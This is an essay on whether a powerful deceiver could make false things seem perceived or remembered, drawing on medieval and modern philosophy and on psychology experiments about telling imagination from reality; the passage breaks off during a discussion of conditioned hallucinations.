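# Could a powerful agent make false things seem perceived, and what would that mean for trusting your own evidence?

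## What would it take to fool someone completely?

Nearly everything people know comes from their senses, their memory and what other people tell them. Philosophers ask whether an agent with enough control over these sources could make someone seem to perceive or remember things that never happened. Psychologists study how far perception and memory go wrong in practice. If deception on that scale is possible, a further question is whether any observation can establish an extraordinary claim about an agent who could carry it out.

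The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined a scene that illustrates the problem, which the blog post *From Norwood Russell Hanson's What I Don't Believe* (2009) reprints with one name changed. One Tuesday morning, a thunderclap knocks everyone on Earth to their knees. Buildings topple, the clouds pull apart, and a Zeus-like figure "towering above us like a hundred Everests" points down at Hanson, complains about his logic-chopping, and declares to everyone that it most certainly exists.

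Suppose one witness to this display did not believe in such beings at all before that morning. She could be wrong about what happened in several ways. There may have been nothing in the sky, and her own mind or senses may have produced the experience. The light and sound may have been real but made by a human crew with hidden projectors. Or an immensely powerful being may have staged the display and lied about what it was.

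In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Cleanthes imagines a similar case, in which a voice in the clouds speaks to every nation at the same instant, to each in its own language. He thinks nobody could hesitate to attribute this to "some design or purpose". That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a hoax, since a hoaxer would also act with a purpose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) shows the gap between power and honesty more plainly. A shabby stranger in an alley says that he runs the world as a computer simulation and offers to save an unimaginable number of lives for five dollars. When his listener refuses, he tears a gap edged with blue fire in the sky. People in the next street scream, apparently because they see it too, and the stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it. The listener is ready to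 accept that the stranger has these powers but still won't believe the promise. Yudkowsky means this stubbornness to look like a fault. The listener relies on his own senses even for other people's evidence, which seems to add a great deal. He hears the screams himself and would have to read the observatories' report himself.

### Perceiving, hallucinating and remembering

Perception here means an experience caused in the normal way by the thing it seems to show. For example, light reflects off a churchyard into the witness's eyes, and she sees the churchyard. In an illusion, the thing is there but looks different from how it is. *The Problem of Perception* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. A hallucination is an experience that seems like perception, but the thing it seems to show isn't there.

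Everyday verbs blur these distinctions. *Perception, philosophical perspectives* explains that philosophers usually treat "see" and "hear" as success verbs. Nobody can see a dagger that does not exist, so Macbeth only seemed to see one. Likewise, a witness who says she saw a giant in the sky is claiming that the giant was there, which her experience alone doesn't establish.

The words "in the normal way" matter too. Suppose a deceiver feeds the image of a churchyard straight into the witness's brain while a real churchyard that looks exactly the same happens to be in front of her. What she seems to see is there, but she does not see it, because the real churchyard plays no part in producing her experience. If someone had flattened it overnight, she would have noticed no difference. A deceiver can also mislead her without causing a hallucination. If hidden projectors light up the clouds, she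 perceives real light on real clouds and is mistaken only about where the light comes from.

A false memory is a sense of remembering an event that did not happen. Some psychologists use the term more broadly; *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement* quotes a definition that also includes gross distortions of events that did happen. A person with a false belief about the past, by contrast, accepts that an event happened but has no sense of remembering it.

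People quite often believe that an event happened without remembering it, or the reverse. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, give the example of a first birthday party, which people can be sure took place though they remember nothing of it. If the parents in fact forgot the day, their grown child has a false belief about the past but no false memory. Some people also vividly remember an event that they don't believe happened, which psychologists call a non-believed memory. So a deceiver who wants a witness to vouch next year for a sign in the sky that never appeared can work on both her memory and her belief, and might succeed with only one.

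### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

Philosophers who argue from hallucination usually stipulate that it is indistinguishable from perception. That can mean two quite different things.

Fooling someone completely can mean that she cannot tell at the time that she is not perceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) specifies that she cannot tell this through introspection alone. Philosophers disagree about whether a perception and a matching hallucination are the same kind of mental event, but those who say they differ do not deny that such hallucinations are possible.

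Fooling someone completely can also mean that no later check would reveal the error, which is much harder to achieve. The Daily Dot reported on a man with schizophrenia, named Green, who at times believes he is talking to another person when he is hallucinating. His service dog, Luna, greets people on command. If nobody is there, she sits down and looks up at him, and he knows that he is hallucinating. He also looks at the spot through his phone's camera, where the figures do not appear. Psychiatric News reported the same use of dogs, under the name "hallucination discernment", and quoted an advocate who had heard from owners that it was life changing. The evidence for the practice is anecdotal, but the logic of the check is sound. Green can learn from Luna within seconds what he cannot discover by introspection.

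Many hallucinations do not fool the person having them, even while they are happening. Children with Charles Bonnet syndrome, a condition in which people with impaired sight have visual hallucinations, commonly cope by reminding themselves that the figures are not real, according to *'They're creepy creatures with human-like features'*. Philosophical arguments use perfect hallucinations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as merely possible events, unlike the hallucinations that drugs or mental disorders produce. The fact that people hallucinate therefore does not show that someone could keep a person fooled for good.

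To fool someone completely, a deceiver must keep her from detecting the deception both at the time and through any check she could make afterwards. Whether that is possible depends on which checks the deceiver can control.

### Four levels of access

The deceiver's level of access is how much of a person it controls. It may control her surroundings and what others tell her, all her sensory input, her memory, or the brain itself.

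A deceiver who controls only surroundings and testimony leaves the victim's faculties in working order. An everyday case is the telephone scam described in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in which someone poses as a relative or friend who desperately needs money. A separate FTC alert warns that a caller with a cloned voice will sound just like the loved one. The recommended checks are to hang up and ring the relative on a number known to be right, try another family member, or ask something only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have. Each check relies on something the scammer doesn't control. The witness to the sign in the sky could likewise drive towards the hills to look for projectors, or ring a friend on another continent. Her checks fail only if the deceiver got to those places before her, so the more of them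 she makes, the bigger the conspiracy has to be.

Control over all sensory input removes every check of that kind at once. A virtual reality headset with headphones controls sight and hearing, but the wearer still feels the floor under her feet and the weight on her head. If touch, smell and balance were controlled too, ringing a friend would no longer help, because the friend's voice, the sight of a dog sitting down and an astronomer's report would all arrive through the same feed. The victim would still have her memory and her reasoning. She might remember putting the headset on. She could notice that the scene contradicts itself or what she knows, and she could test it with questions whose answers she can work out in her head. The deceiver would have to keep the scene consistent with what she remembers from the day before.

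A deceiver might also alter someone's memories without affecting their senses. Memories can be false even without a deceiver. For example, a woman clearly recalls falling off a horse as a child, and her brother points out that the fall was his. People often deal with such doubts, and the review *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* notes that they use various strategies to find out whether an experience really happened. It adds that students described actively searching for physical evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention photographs and the word of other people, and say that asking others takes little effort but is less reliable. These checks work as long as the deceiver can't also manipulate the photographs or the brother.

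But people also rely on memory for the results of their earlier checks. By Friday, a witness who carefully examined the sky on Tuesday has only her memory of doing so and any notes she took. A deceiver with access to both her memory and her senses could give her a memory of a thorough investigation she never made, then show her notes from it. She could still think about what is in front of her and look for memories that clash, but she could not rely on anything she had established before.

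Dreams give most people some idea of what access to the brain itself would allow. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* quotes the dream researcher Allan Hobson on one of his own dreams, in which he hallucinated sights and sounds that were not in his bedroom and believed in them "despite gross internal inconsistencies". His ability to catch the inconsistencies had failed too. A deceiver with this kind of access, such as Descartes' all-deceiving demon, would not need a convincing scene, because he could produce the conviction directly. His victim might see a check fail and still feel certain that it had passed.

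While such control lasts, the deceiver can fake the result of any check the victim makes, so she can only hope that the control lapses. *To be or not to be hallucinating*, which deals with strange experiences on the edge of sleep, gives advice that depends on such a lapse. A person who wants to know whether she is awake and hallucinating can describe the thing to somebody else ("do you see that giraffe"), but the other person should later confirm that the conversation took place and that she was not talking in her sleep. Otherwise she might have dreamt the answer along with the giraffe. The later confirmation helps because sleep ends. It would be no more reliable than the first conversation against a deceiver whose control never lapsed.

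### Weighing the evidence in odds

Even a witness who can make good checks has to decide how far they should move her, and that depends partly on how unlikely the claim seemed to begin with. Her prior is the probability she gives the claim before the observation, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds:

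posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds in favour of a claim start at 1 to 1,000, and she then observes something 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. The claim's probability has risen from about 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Counting cases shows why the rule works. Suppose the claim is true in 100 situations and false in 100,000, and the observation occurs every time the claim is true and one time in a hundred when it is false. The observation then occurs in 100 situations where the claim is true and 1,000 where it is false, so the odds are again 1 to 10. The claim is still probably false, even though the observation is strong evidence for it.

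Evidence can overcome much longer odds. *Pascal's Muggle* gives the example of twenty coin tosses. Any particular sequence has a prior of about one in a million (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), yet someone who watches the tosses and writes down the results immediately believes that sequence occurred, and she is right to. This is an easy case because she would almost certainly not have seen that sequence unless the coin had landed that way.

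A deception hypothesis explains an observation by trickery, error or a fault in the observer, rather than by the truth of the claim. A good enough deceiver would show the witness under the open sky the same figure and let her hear the same voice, which pushes the likelihood ratio between the claim and deception towards one. To certify the claim, her evidence would have to make it highly probable against every rival that predicts the same observation, including deception. How much weight she should give deception depends first on whether anyone could manufacture an experience like hers.

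## Can an experience be fabricated in principle?

When someone sees a churchyard, light travels from the stones to her eyes, her eyes send signals along the optic nerves, and the signals change the state of her brain. Only the end of this chain lies inside her. Philosophers who think an agent could fabricate the sight of a churchyard start from that fact and argue in four steps:

1. How things seem to a person at a given moment depends on the state of her brain at that moment.
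2. More than one cause can put a brain into the same state.
3. So an agent with enough knowledge and control could put her brain into the state it would be in if she saw a churchyard, although no churchyard is there.
4. She would then have an experience that she could not tell, at the time, from seeing a churchyard.

Anyone who accepts step 1 assumes that nothing outside the brain makes a further difference to how things seem. This assumption doesn't require materialism. Descartes believed in an immaterial soul, but he also thought that the soul learns about the world through the brain, which is enough for step 1.

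A philosophical short story reprinted in the blog post *The Story of a Brain* (2007) pushes this assumption further. In the story, some men can give a friend the experience of a pond with no pond present. One character argues that the pond was therefore never necessary, in principle, for the experience. He then points out that his colleagues are about to drop another normal condition in the same way, namely that the two halves of the friend's brain lie next to each other. A reader who readily accepts that the pond is unnecessary may doubt that the experience would survive separating the halves, but a deceiver only needs to produce the experience without the pond.

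Step 2 is a claim about nerves. Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), illustrates it with an analogy he takes from Descartes. Great houses used to have wires running from each room to labelled bells in the pantry. A prankster who tugged the parlour wire anywhere along its length would send the butler to an empty parlour. Descartes thought that a tug at the right point on a nerve would likewise affect the mind just as the usual cause does. He used this idea to explain phantom limbs, where amputees feel itches and pains in a foot they no longer have. This assumes that the usual nerve signal, like the ring of the bell, carries no mark of its origin that a substitute would lack.

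The largest assumption is the one in step 3 about the agent's ability. The agent would have to know which of this person's brain states goes with seeing a churchyard, and then act on a vast number of cells at the right times. Present methods of brain stimulation are far from able to do this. "Possible in principle" means only that the fabrication involves no contradiction and breaks no known law of nature.

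The conclusion concerns how things seem to her and leaves open what she will believe, since some people know that they are hallucinating.

### From sceptics to scientists

Versions of this reasoning long predate neuroscience. Some Stoics held that a person knows something only if nothing else could have produced the same appearance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Skepticism* (2009), the Academic sceptics, from Plato's school, replied that no appearance meets this standard. A dream, for instance, could produce the image of a tree beside a house.

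In *Deliverance from Error*, a memoir from about 1100, Al-Ghazālī describes losing confidence in his senses. A shadow looks still, but an hour later it has moved. A star looks the size of a coin, but geometry shows that it is larger than the earth. He had used reason to correct sight in both cases, and he wondered whether some further faculty might one day correct reason. That no such faculty had appeared did not prove that none existed. Dreams strengthened his doubt, since a dreamer is sure of things he will dismiss on waking. He could not refute the doubt by argument, because any proof would have to start from the truths he was doubting. It lasted nearly two months and ended, by his account, when God cast a light into his breast.

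Al-Ghazālī considers a case without deception, in which a man says that three is more than ten and turns a stick into a snake to prove it. Al-Ghazālī says he would wonder how the man did it but still believe that ten is more.

The idea of a powerful deceiver came from Christian theology. In 1277 the Bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions as heretical, and the condemnation strongly emphasized God's power to do anything that involves no contradiction. Philosophers then had to ask whether that power included deceiving people.

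William of Ockham, an English Franciscan of the early fourteenth century, worked out the central case. In *Philosophical Writings*, a modern selection from his work, he begins with the theologians' maxim that God can produce directly whatever he produces by means of created things. A star normally causes someone to see it. But the seeing is in the observer and the star is in the sky, so they are separate things, and God could destroy the star and keep the observer seeing it. This is the same argument as the one from brain states, with God in place of the brain scientist.

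Ockham used the term "intuitive cognition" for the direct awareness by which people know whether or not a thing exists. He thought that if God preserved a perfect intuitive cognition of the star after it was gone, the observer would know from that cognition that the star was gone. Elsewhere he allowed that God could make someone falsely believe that an absent thing is present, though such a belief would not count as evident knowledge.

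His other limit concerned God himself. God can replace any created cause, but nothing can happen without its first cause, so God cannot give anyone the vision of God without being present. On this view the vision of God, unlike the star, could not be a fabrication. But a witness to a divine appearance would still need some way of knowing that she was having that vision and not something she could not tell apart from it.

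Adam Wodeham, who had been Ockham's secretary, held that an observer has no clear way to tell a true perception from a false one if God chooses to deceive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. William Crathorn, who taught at Oxford around 1330, used the example of a torch whirled through the dark, which looks like a circle of fire. He said God could keep that circle "in your head" for a year, and you would seem to see a flaming ring outside you all that time. Crathorn resolved the doubt by appealing to God's goodness.

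Robert Holcot, a Dominican of the same period, was less reassuring. Denery (2005), in *From Sacred Mystery to Divine Deception*, shows that Holcot came to the question through the Eucharist, in which, according to Catholic doctrine, bread becomes the body of Christ but still looks like bread. Holcot accepted that God could likewise make the entire universe look like a fly, and concluded that nobody can be absolutely certain about any particular thing in front of them. He trusted his eyes anyway, because he believed that God had not revealed any such transformations and would not make them without some great benefit. Holcot also thought that God does deceive sinners and demons. He defined a lie as a falsehood told with an "inordinate" intention to deceive, so he held that God, whose intentions are never inordinate, can knowingly assert something false without lying.

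Crathorn's God acts on the observer's head, while Holcot's leaves the observer alone and changes what lies behind the appearance. Thomas Aquinas had already allowed for both methods, which this report calls two levels of access. Some worshippers reported seeing a small child or a piece of flesh in the priest's hands, and according to Denery's summary, Aquinas explained that God either acted on their eyes or altered the surface of the bread.

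In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes raises doubts of increasing scope. He has often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by the fire, and he can find no certain mark that separates waking from sleep. This does not cast doubt on arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or dreaming. But an all-powerful God could have given him all his perceptions of earth and sky although neither exists, and could also make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. To make him add wrongly, God would have to control his judgement as well as his senses.

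Descartes notes that some people would rather deny that such a God exists. He replies that the less powerful the cause of his existence, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always mistaken. The doubt therefore doesn't depend on a deceiver.

Descartes introduces the malignant demon only at the end, as a deliberate exercise. He still considers his ordinary opinions "highly probable" and knows that habit will pull him back to them, so he pretends that a demon is deceiving him to maintain his doubt. The one thing the demon can't do is make Descartes think that he exists when he doesn't.

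Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with scientists who remove a sleeper's brain, keep it alive in a vat and send signals into its severed nerves. The argument no longer needed theology, and people could ask how the scientists would do it.

### The cost of a world that someone can explore

Dennett is wary of claims that something is possible in principle, since even a stainless-steel ladder to the moon is possible in principle. He imagines scientists trying to fabricate a person's experience, starting with easy effects. They pipe music into the auditory nerves, then add the signals for lying down, for warmth on the belly and for grains of sand against the back. The victim concludes that she is on a beach, paralysed and blind. Next they try to let her wiggle one finger in the sand. This is harder, because how the sand feels depends on how she decides to move.

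If the scientists prepare every response in advance, the number they need grows exponentially. With just ten distinguishable choices each second, she could follow 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, different sequences in ten seconds and 10<sup>60</sup> in a minute, which is more than anyone could store. The alternative is to calculate each response as she moves, which Dennett thought would be too much for even the fastest computer.

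These two difficulties are different, though. Scientists who calculate as they go need only the sequence she actually follows, which in this example means sixty responses for a minute of exploring. Each response might be extremely hard to work out, but the number of responses grows only in proportion to the length of the experience. Dennett's remaining objection is therefore about computing power, and an agent with enough of it could overcome that objection. He says himself that Descartes was wise to give the demon infinite powers, and that the task is not strictly infinite. He also concludes that we are not brains in vats, but this follows only if any possible captors have resources roughly like ours.

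Dennett's argument is more useful as an account of what makes deception difficult. He calls a hallucination "strong" if it seems to be a solid, lasting object in the world, such as a ghost that talks back, resists when touched, casts a shadow and has a back you can walk round to see. Such a hallucination is hard to produce almost entirely because the victim is free to investigate. Within a couple of seconds, a sceptic can scratch a dubious coin, ring it, taste it and watch the light on it. Making a counterfeit coin that passes some of these tests is easy, but faking the coin with nerve signals alone is enormously harder.

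A deceiver can make the task easier in several ways, most of which Dennett describes. The deceiver can use real objects. Flight simulators put the trainee in a real cockpit on hydraulic lifts, and the best way to convince a man that he is caged with a gorilla is to hire an actor in a gorilla suit. The deceiver can also choose a victim who doesn't investigate. People who hallucinate usually just stand and marvel, and Dennett suspects that detailed hallucinations depend on this passivity. Finally, the deceiver can steer the investigation, as a card magician does when he lets someone "freely" choose the only card ready to be turned over.

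The easiest method is to let the victim supply the content. Dennett describes a party game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a dream that, unknown to him, doesn't exist. The others answer according to the last letter of each question, unless that would contradict an earlier answer, and the player builds a bizarre story out of his own guesses. Dennett suggests that hallucinations may arise in a similar way, when the brain generates expectations as usual and random noise seems to confirm them. He calls this a sketch that proves nothing yet. If it is roughly right, a deceiver who could tamper with the confirming signals wouldn't have to compose a scene, although he would have little control over what the victim saw.

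### Objections about meaning, seeing and reality

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argued that a lifelong brain in a vat could not think that it was one, because words refer to things only through the right kind of causal contact. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn Churchill, because it has had no such contact with him. A brain that had always lived in a vat would have learned the word "vat" from the images its machine supplied, so the word would refer to something in those images or in the machine's program. If it thought "I am a brain in a vat", the thought would be false, because the brain is not in what it calls a "vat". People with ordinary bodies would also be wrong to think those words, so, on Putnam's view, nobody who says "I have always been a brain in a vat" can be right.

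Putnam's argument doesn't help someone whom scientists kidnapped and put in a vat last night. She learned the word "vat" from real vats, so if she suspects this morning that she is in one, she is right. Even for a brain that has always been in a vat, Putnam's conclusion is about what the brain can say. Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that a victim is no better off because she lacks the concepts to describe her predicament.

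Disjunctivists deny that a person could have the same experience with and without its object. John McDowell gives an influential version of this view in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982). When it looks to someone as though there is a churchyard, either the churchyard itself is open to her view or it merely looks that way, and McDowell denies that the same inner state is present in both cases. M. G. F. Martin, in "The Limits of Self-Awareness" (2004), treats the churchyard as part of the experience of seeing it. He thinks there may be nothing more to say about a perfectly matching hallucination than that the person cannot, by reflection, distinguish it from seeing.

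If they are right, no agent, however powerful, can make anyone *see* a churchyard that isn't there. But the argument above concludes only that an agent can give its victim an experience she can't tell from seeing, and Martin's account of hallucination allows for that. The dispute matters more for the person who really does see the churchyard, because McDowell thinks she has better grounds for her belief than the victim does.

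David Chalmers, in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and later in *Reality+* (2022), accepts that a complete simulation is possible but denies that it would be an illusion. Someone who had always lived in one would be right that there was a tree in her garden. The tree would ultimately be made of computation, which would be a surprising discovery about trees, but it would still grow, lose its leaves and block the light. His view is persuasive to the extent that being a tree means behaving like one and affecting other things as trees do. Those who think a real tree must also be made of a particular kind of stuff at bottom will not accept it.

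Chalmers agrees that a recent captive's beliefs about her surroundings would be largely false. If she believes she is in Leeds but her brain is in a laboratory in Ohio, she is wrong about where she is. People in a lifelong simulation could be deceived too. Its operator could tamper with one inhabitant's brain so that she alone saw a giant over the hills, even though the simulated world contained no giant.

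### Which deceptions the argument covers

The four steps apply most directly to a deceiver with access to the brain. A deceiver who controls all sensory input instead supplies the signals that a churchyard would have sent, and the victim's brain produces the experience from them. The bell-pull reasoning covers that case as long as the signals match.

The argument also extends to memory, because seeming to remember something depends on the present state of the brain too. Bertrand Russell observed in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that there is no contradiction in supposing that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. To create a false memory, a deceiver would only have to change the traces that the past left in someone's brain. We hardly need the argument to show that a deceiver could mislead someone by controlling only surroundings and testimony,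 since the victim would perceive something real, such as a man in a gorilla suit.

None of the objections does much to rule out that the figure the witness saw in the sky was fabricated. Putnam and Chalmers are concerned with victims who have never known anything but a false world, and she grew up in the real one. The difficulty Dennett raises grows with the time a victim has to explore, and she may have had very little. A ten-second apparition is about two million times shorter than a year in a false world, which would contain about 21 million seconds of waking experience for someone awake sixteen hours a day.

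The deceiver has even less to fabricate because he leaves most of her experience alone. He has to make up the giant, but the real hills, the wind and the feel of her own body are already there and consistent with one another. A giant in the sky is also too far away to touch, and she can't walk round it in ten seconds, so she will probably just stand and marvel.

But after ten seconds the deception ends and the witness perceives the real world again. If she alone saw buildings topple, she will find them still standing.

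## How does the brain tell perceiving from imagining?

During those ten seconds, the witness has no second view of the sky to compare with what she sees. Her brain can sort the experience as perceived or imagined only by features of the signal and of her own state, such as how strong the signal is or whether she was trying to picture something. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. The deceiver's false signal will pass for perception if it has the right features, even if it differs in many other ways from the signal a real giant would have sent to her brain.

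People need a way to tell imagining from seeing because the two use much of the same machinery. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of picturing a couch at various angles to work out whether it will fit through the front door. This works because the brain has learned from years of watching things move how objects look when they turn. A separate system for imagining would need its own copy of that knowledge, which would be very inefficient. But with a shared system, someone who pictures the couch indoors might believe it is already there.

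Recordings from single brain cells confirm the overlap. Varun Wadia and his team worked with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to Caltech's *Imagine That*, the patients looked at objects, such as a bird or a saxophone, and then imagined some of them. Roughly 40 per cent of the cells responded again in much the same way, and the team could reconstruct the imagined object from the recordings. But the two states differ enough that a computer could distinguish seen objects from imagined ones using only a few of these cells, as Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*. Nobody yet knows what difference the computer detected, or whether the rest of the brain uses it.

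### Real pictures taken for imaginary ones

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to stare at a point on a screen and picture a tomato, a leaf or a banana there. She secretly projected a faint patch of the right colour and shape onto the same spot, just bright enough to see under normal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, nobody realised the patches were real, except on a couple of occasions when someone mishandled the projector. Yet the patches affected what people reported. Some who had tried to picture a horizontal banana were surprised to find themselves imagining an upright one. People also added details of their own, and one said the title on an imagined book was readable.

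Perky's subjects mistook something real for something imagined, which is the reverse of what most deceivers would want. But the result suggests that perception has no mark that people always notice.

Perky's result is less dramatic than it sounds. Onlookers who weren't trying to imagine anything saw the patches clearly. When Sydney Segal tried to repeat the experiment decades later, her subjects noticed the patches too, and she got Perky's result only after relaxing them. Some of them then pictured the New York skyline while she projected a faint image of a tomato, and they reported imagining New York at sunset.

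Segal concluded that imagining something makes people worse at detecting faint pictures, not that imagining and perceiving are inherently indistinguishable. She measured this with d′, a score for how well someone detects a stimulus, where zero means not at all. In one experiment reported by Reeves (2026) in *Imagery*, d′ fell from 2.74 to 1.70 when people held a picture in mind. Reeves argues that a matching mental image strengthens the signal from a real object but also adds noise. On his account, imagining helps people detect a target they can barely see but makes detection harder when the target is clearer.

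### Telling memories from inventions

The same problem arises for memory, since a daydream also leaves traces in the brain. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, in "Reality Monitoring" (1981), argued that people infer a memory's source from its contents. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises the later version of their theory, in which memories carry no label showing their source, so people rely on the amount of sensory detail, the context, and traces of the mental work that produced the experience. Memories of perceived events tend to have more detail and context, while memories of imagined ones tend to have more traces of mental work.

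Suppose a woman remembers a speech at a wedding. If she also remembers the smell of the lilies and who sat next to her, she will probably judge that she heard it. If she remembers trying out several versions of the opening joke, she will probably conclude that she only planned it.

These clues are useful but fallible. Someone could mistake a detailed, effortless daydream for a real event, or think she had only planned a dull conversation that she actually had. A deceiver could exploit this by supplying detail and context and hiding the effort of imagining, much as psychologists do when they get people to picture invented childhood events.

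### Adding imagined and real signals

The brain could also use mental effort as a clue at the moment of the experience. If the witness is deliberately picturing a giant, her brain might discount any giant-like signal as her own work. Or it might ignore her intentions and rely on the signal's strength, because mental images are usually weaker than perceptions. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) tested which of these happens.

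Once people know that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them. Each participant could therefore give only one useful answer, so the researchers recruited hundreds of people online. They asked each person to look at flickering visual noise and imagine a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. After each attempt, participants rated how vivid the image was, from 1 to 5. On the tenth attempt, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until people could just about detect it. It was tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether there had really been a grating on the screen.

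If the brain kept imagined and real signals apart, matching tilts would make no difference. If it discounted whatever the person meant to imagine, people would call a matching grating real less often. If it added the two signals together, people would call a matching grating real more often, and those who did so would also report more vivid imagery.

The results fitted the idea that imagined and perceived signals add together. Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41 per cent of those shown a grating that matched what they were imagining judged it to be real, compared with 25 per cent of those shown one that did not match. In the matching group, those who judged the grating real rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than those who thought they had only imagined it (2.16).

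Dijkstra and Fleming's model of this is simple:

combined strength = imagined signal + real signal

A person judges that something is real if the combined strength of the perceived and imagined signals exceeds a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 6, a faint grating contributes 4 and imagining it contributes 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they make 7, so the person says she saw a grating. If the imagined grating is tilted differently from the real one, the signals belong to different patterns and don't combine.

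In a second experiment, the researchers showed no grating at all. Of the 339 people in the analysis, 40 said there had been one, and they reported more vivid imagery on average than the others (2.80 against 2.29). The researchers had already excluded another 23 people for reporting the wrong tilt. People who guess should choose each tilt about equally often, so guessing could account for more than half of the 40 reports, but it doesn't explain the difference in vividness.

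In three earlier experiments, reported in *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021), picturing a matching pattern also made people more willing to report one. Segal had found that imagery made people less sensitive but barely changed their willingness to say yes. Reeves notes this conflict but does not resolve it.

The model implies that a strong enough imagined or artificial signal would be indistinguishable from reality. This extrapolates from experiments with faint stripes on a screen, where people are often unsure even about real stripes. Whether it also holds for a giant in a clear sky depends partly on how the brain measures signal strength.

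### A reality signal in the brain

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, used a brain scanner to look for the combined signal. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants again imagined tilted stripes while looking at a noisy screen, but this time they knew they had to say whether real stripes were there. Real stripes appeared on half the trials. People were more likely to report stripes that matched what they were imagining, even when the screen showed only noise.

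The fusiform gyrus, a ridge of visual cortex, is active both when people see things and when they imagine them. In the scans, the more active it was on a given trial, the more likely the person was to say the stripes were real, even when there were none. Its activity was correlated with activity in a network of frontal regions that reflected the yes-or-no judgement. The researchers think one region, the anterior insula, compares the fusiform signal with a threshold.

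So far this is a correlation. To show that the signal causes things to seem real, someone would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether people's judgements changed. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to do this but that it is technically very difficult.

Researchers also disagree about what information the frontal regions use. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast a theory that vividness is the main cue with a theory that the brain has a dedicated signal for marking experiences as real. A deceiver might be able to fake a dedicated signal and make even a faint image seem real, but would have to produce a vivid image if vividness is the main cue.

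Strength is probably not the only cue. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea argue in their 2026 article that no single feature separates every case of imagining from every case of perceiving. People usually leave details out of what they imagine, but not always. They usually control their mental images, but some images are involuntary, and people also control perception when they pay attention to something. The brain would therefore have to weigh several cues and adjust the weights to the situation. Plausibility may be one of these cues. Dijkstra gives the example of a pink elephant, which people would probably not take for real however vividly they pictured it, because they know that pink elephants don't exist.

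*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, still treats signal strength as the main cue. It also reports that researchers could work out what people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, were trying to imagine. They did this using activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The patterns resembled those produced by seeing the same thing in people with ordinary imagery, but not in people with aphantasia. Activity can therefore carry enough information for a computer to read without giving the person any image. If a deceiver put a readable pattern of a giant into the witness's visual cortex, she might still see nothing.

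### Hearing tones that nobody played

Expectation can help a deceiver make false things seem perceived. In the 1940s, the psychologist Douglas Ellson found that people who had repeatedly been shown a light while a sound played sometimes reported the sound when only the light appeared. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used a similar method to find out who is most susceptible.

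They tested 59 people in four groups:

| | Heard voices daily | Did not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosis | 15 | 15 |

The researchers first measured how faint a tone each person could detect. Then, on each of 360 trials, a checkerboard appeared while white noise played, and the participant pressed a button to say whether there had been a tone, holding it down longer if they felt surer. Early on, the checkerboard usually came with a tone that the person could just hear. As the experiment continued, the researchers made more tones fainter and left more out.

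All four groups reported hearing tones that nobody had played. People who heard voices in daily life, whether or not they had a diagnosis, did so more often (p = 0.00006) and with more confidence. The groups were about equally good at detecting tones at the edge of hearing, and differed only when the tone was absent or very faint.

Some of these reports may have been guesses. But parts of the brain that responded to real tones were more active when people reported hearing a tone that hadn't been played than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that at least some of them heard something.

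Powers and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people combine what reaches their ears with what they expect. A parameter, ν, sets the weight of expectation relative to the evidence, with equal weights at ν = 1 and more weight on expectation above 1. As a simplified example, suppose the sound alone suggests a 10 per cent chance that there was a tone, while past trials suggest 80 per cent. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 45 per cent. If expectation counts three times as much, the estimate is (10 + 3 × 80) / 4, or 62.5 per cent, and the person will probably say she heard a tone. The voice-hearers had higher values of ν than the others, again regardless of diagnosis.

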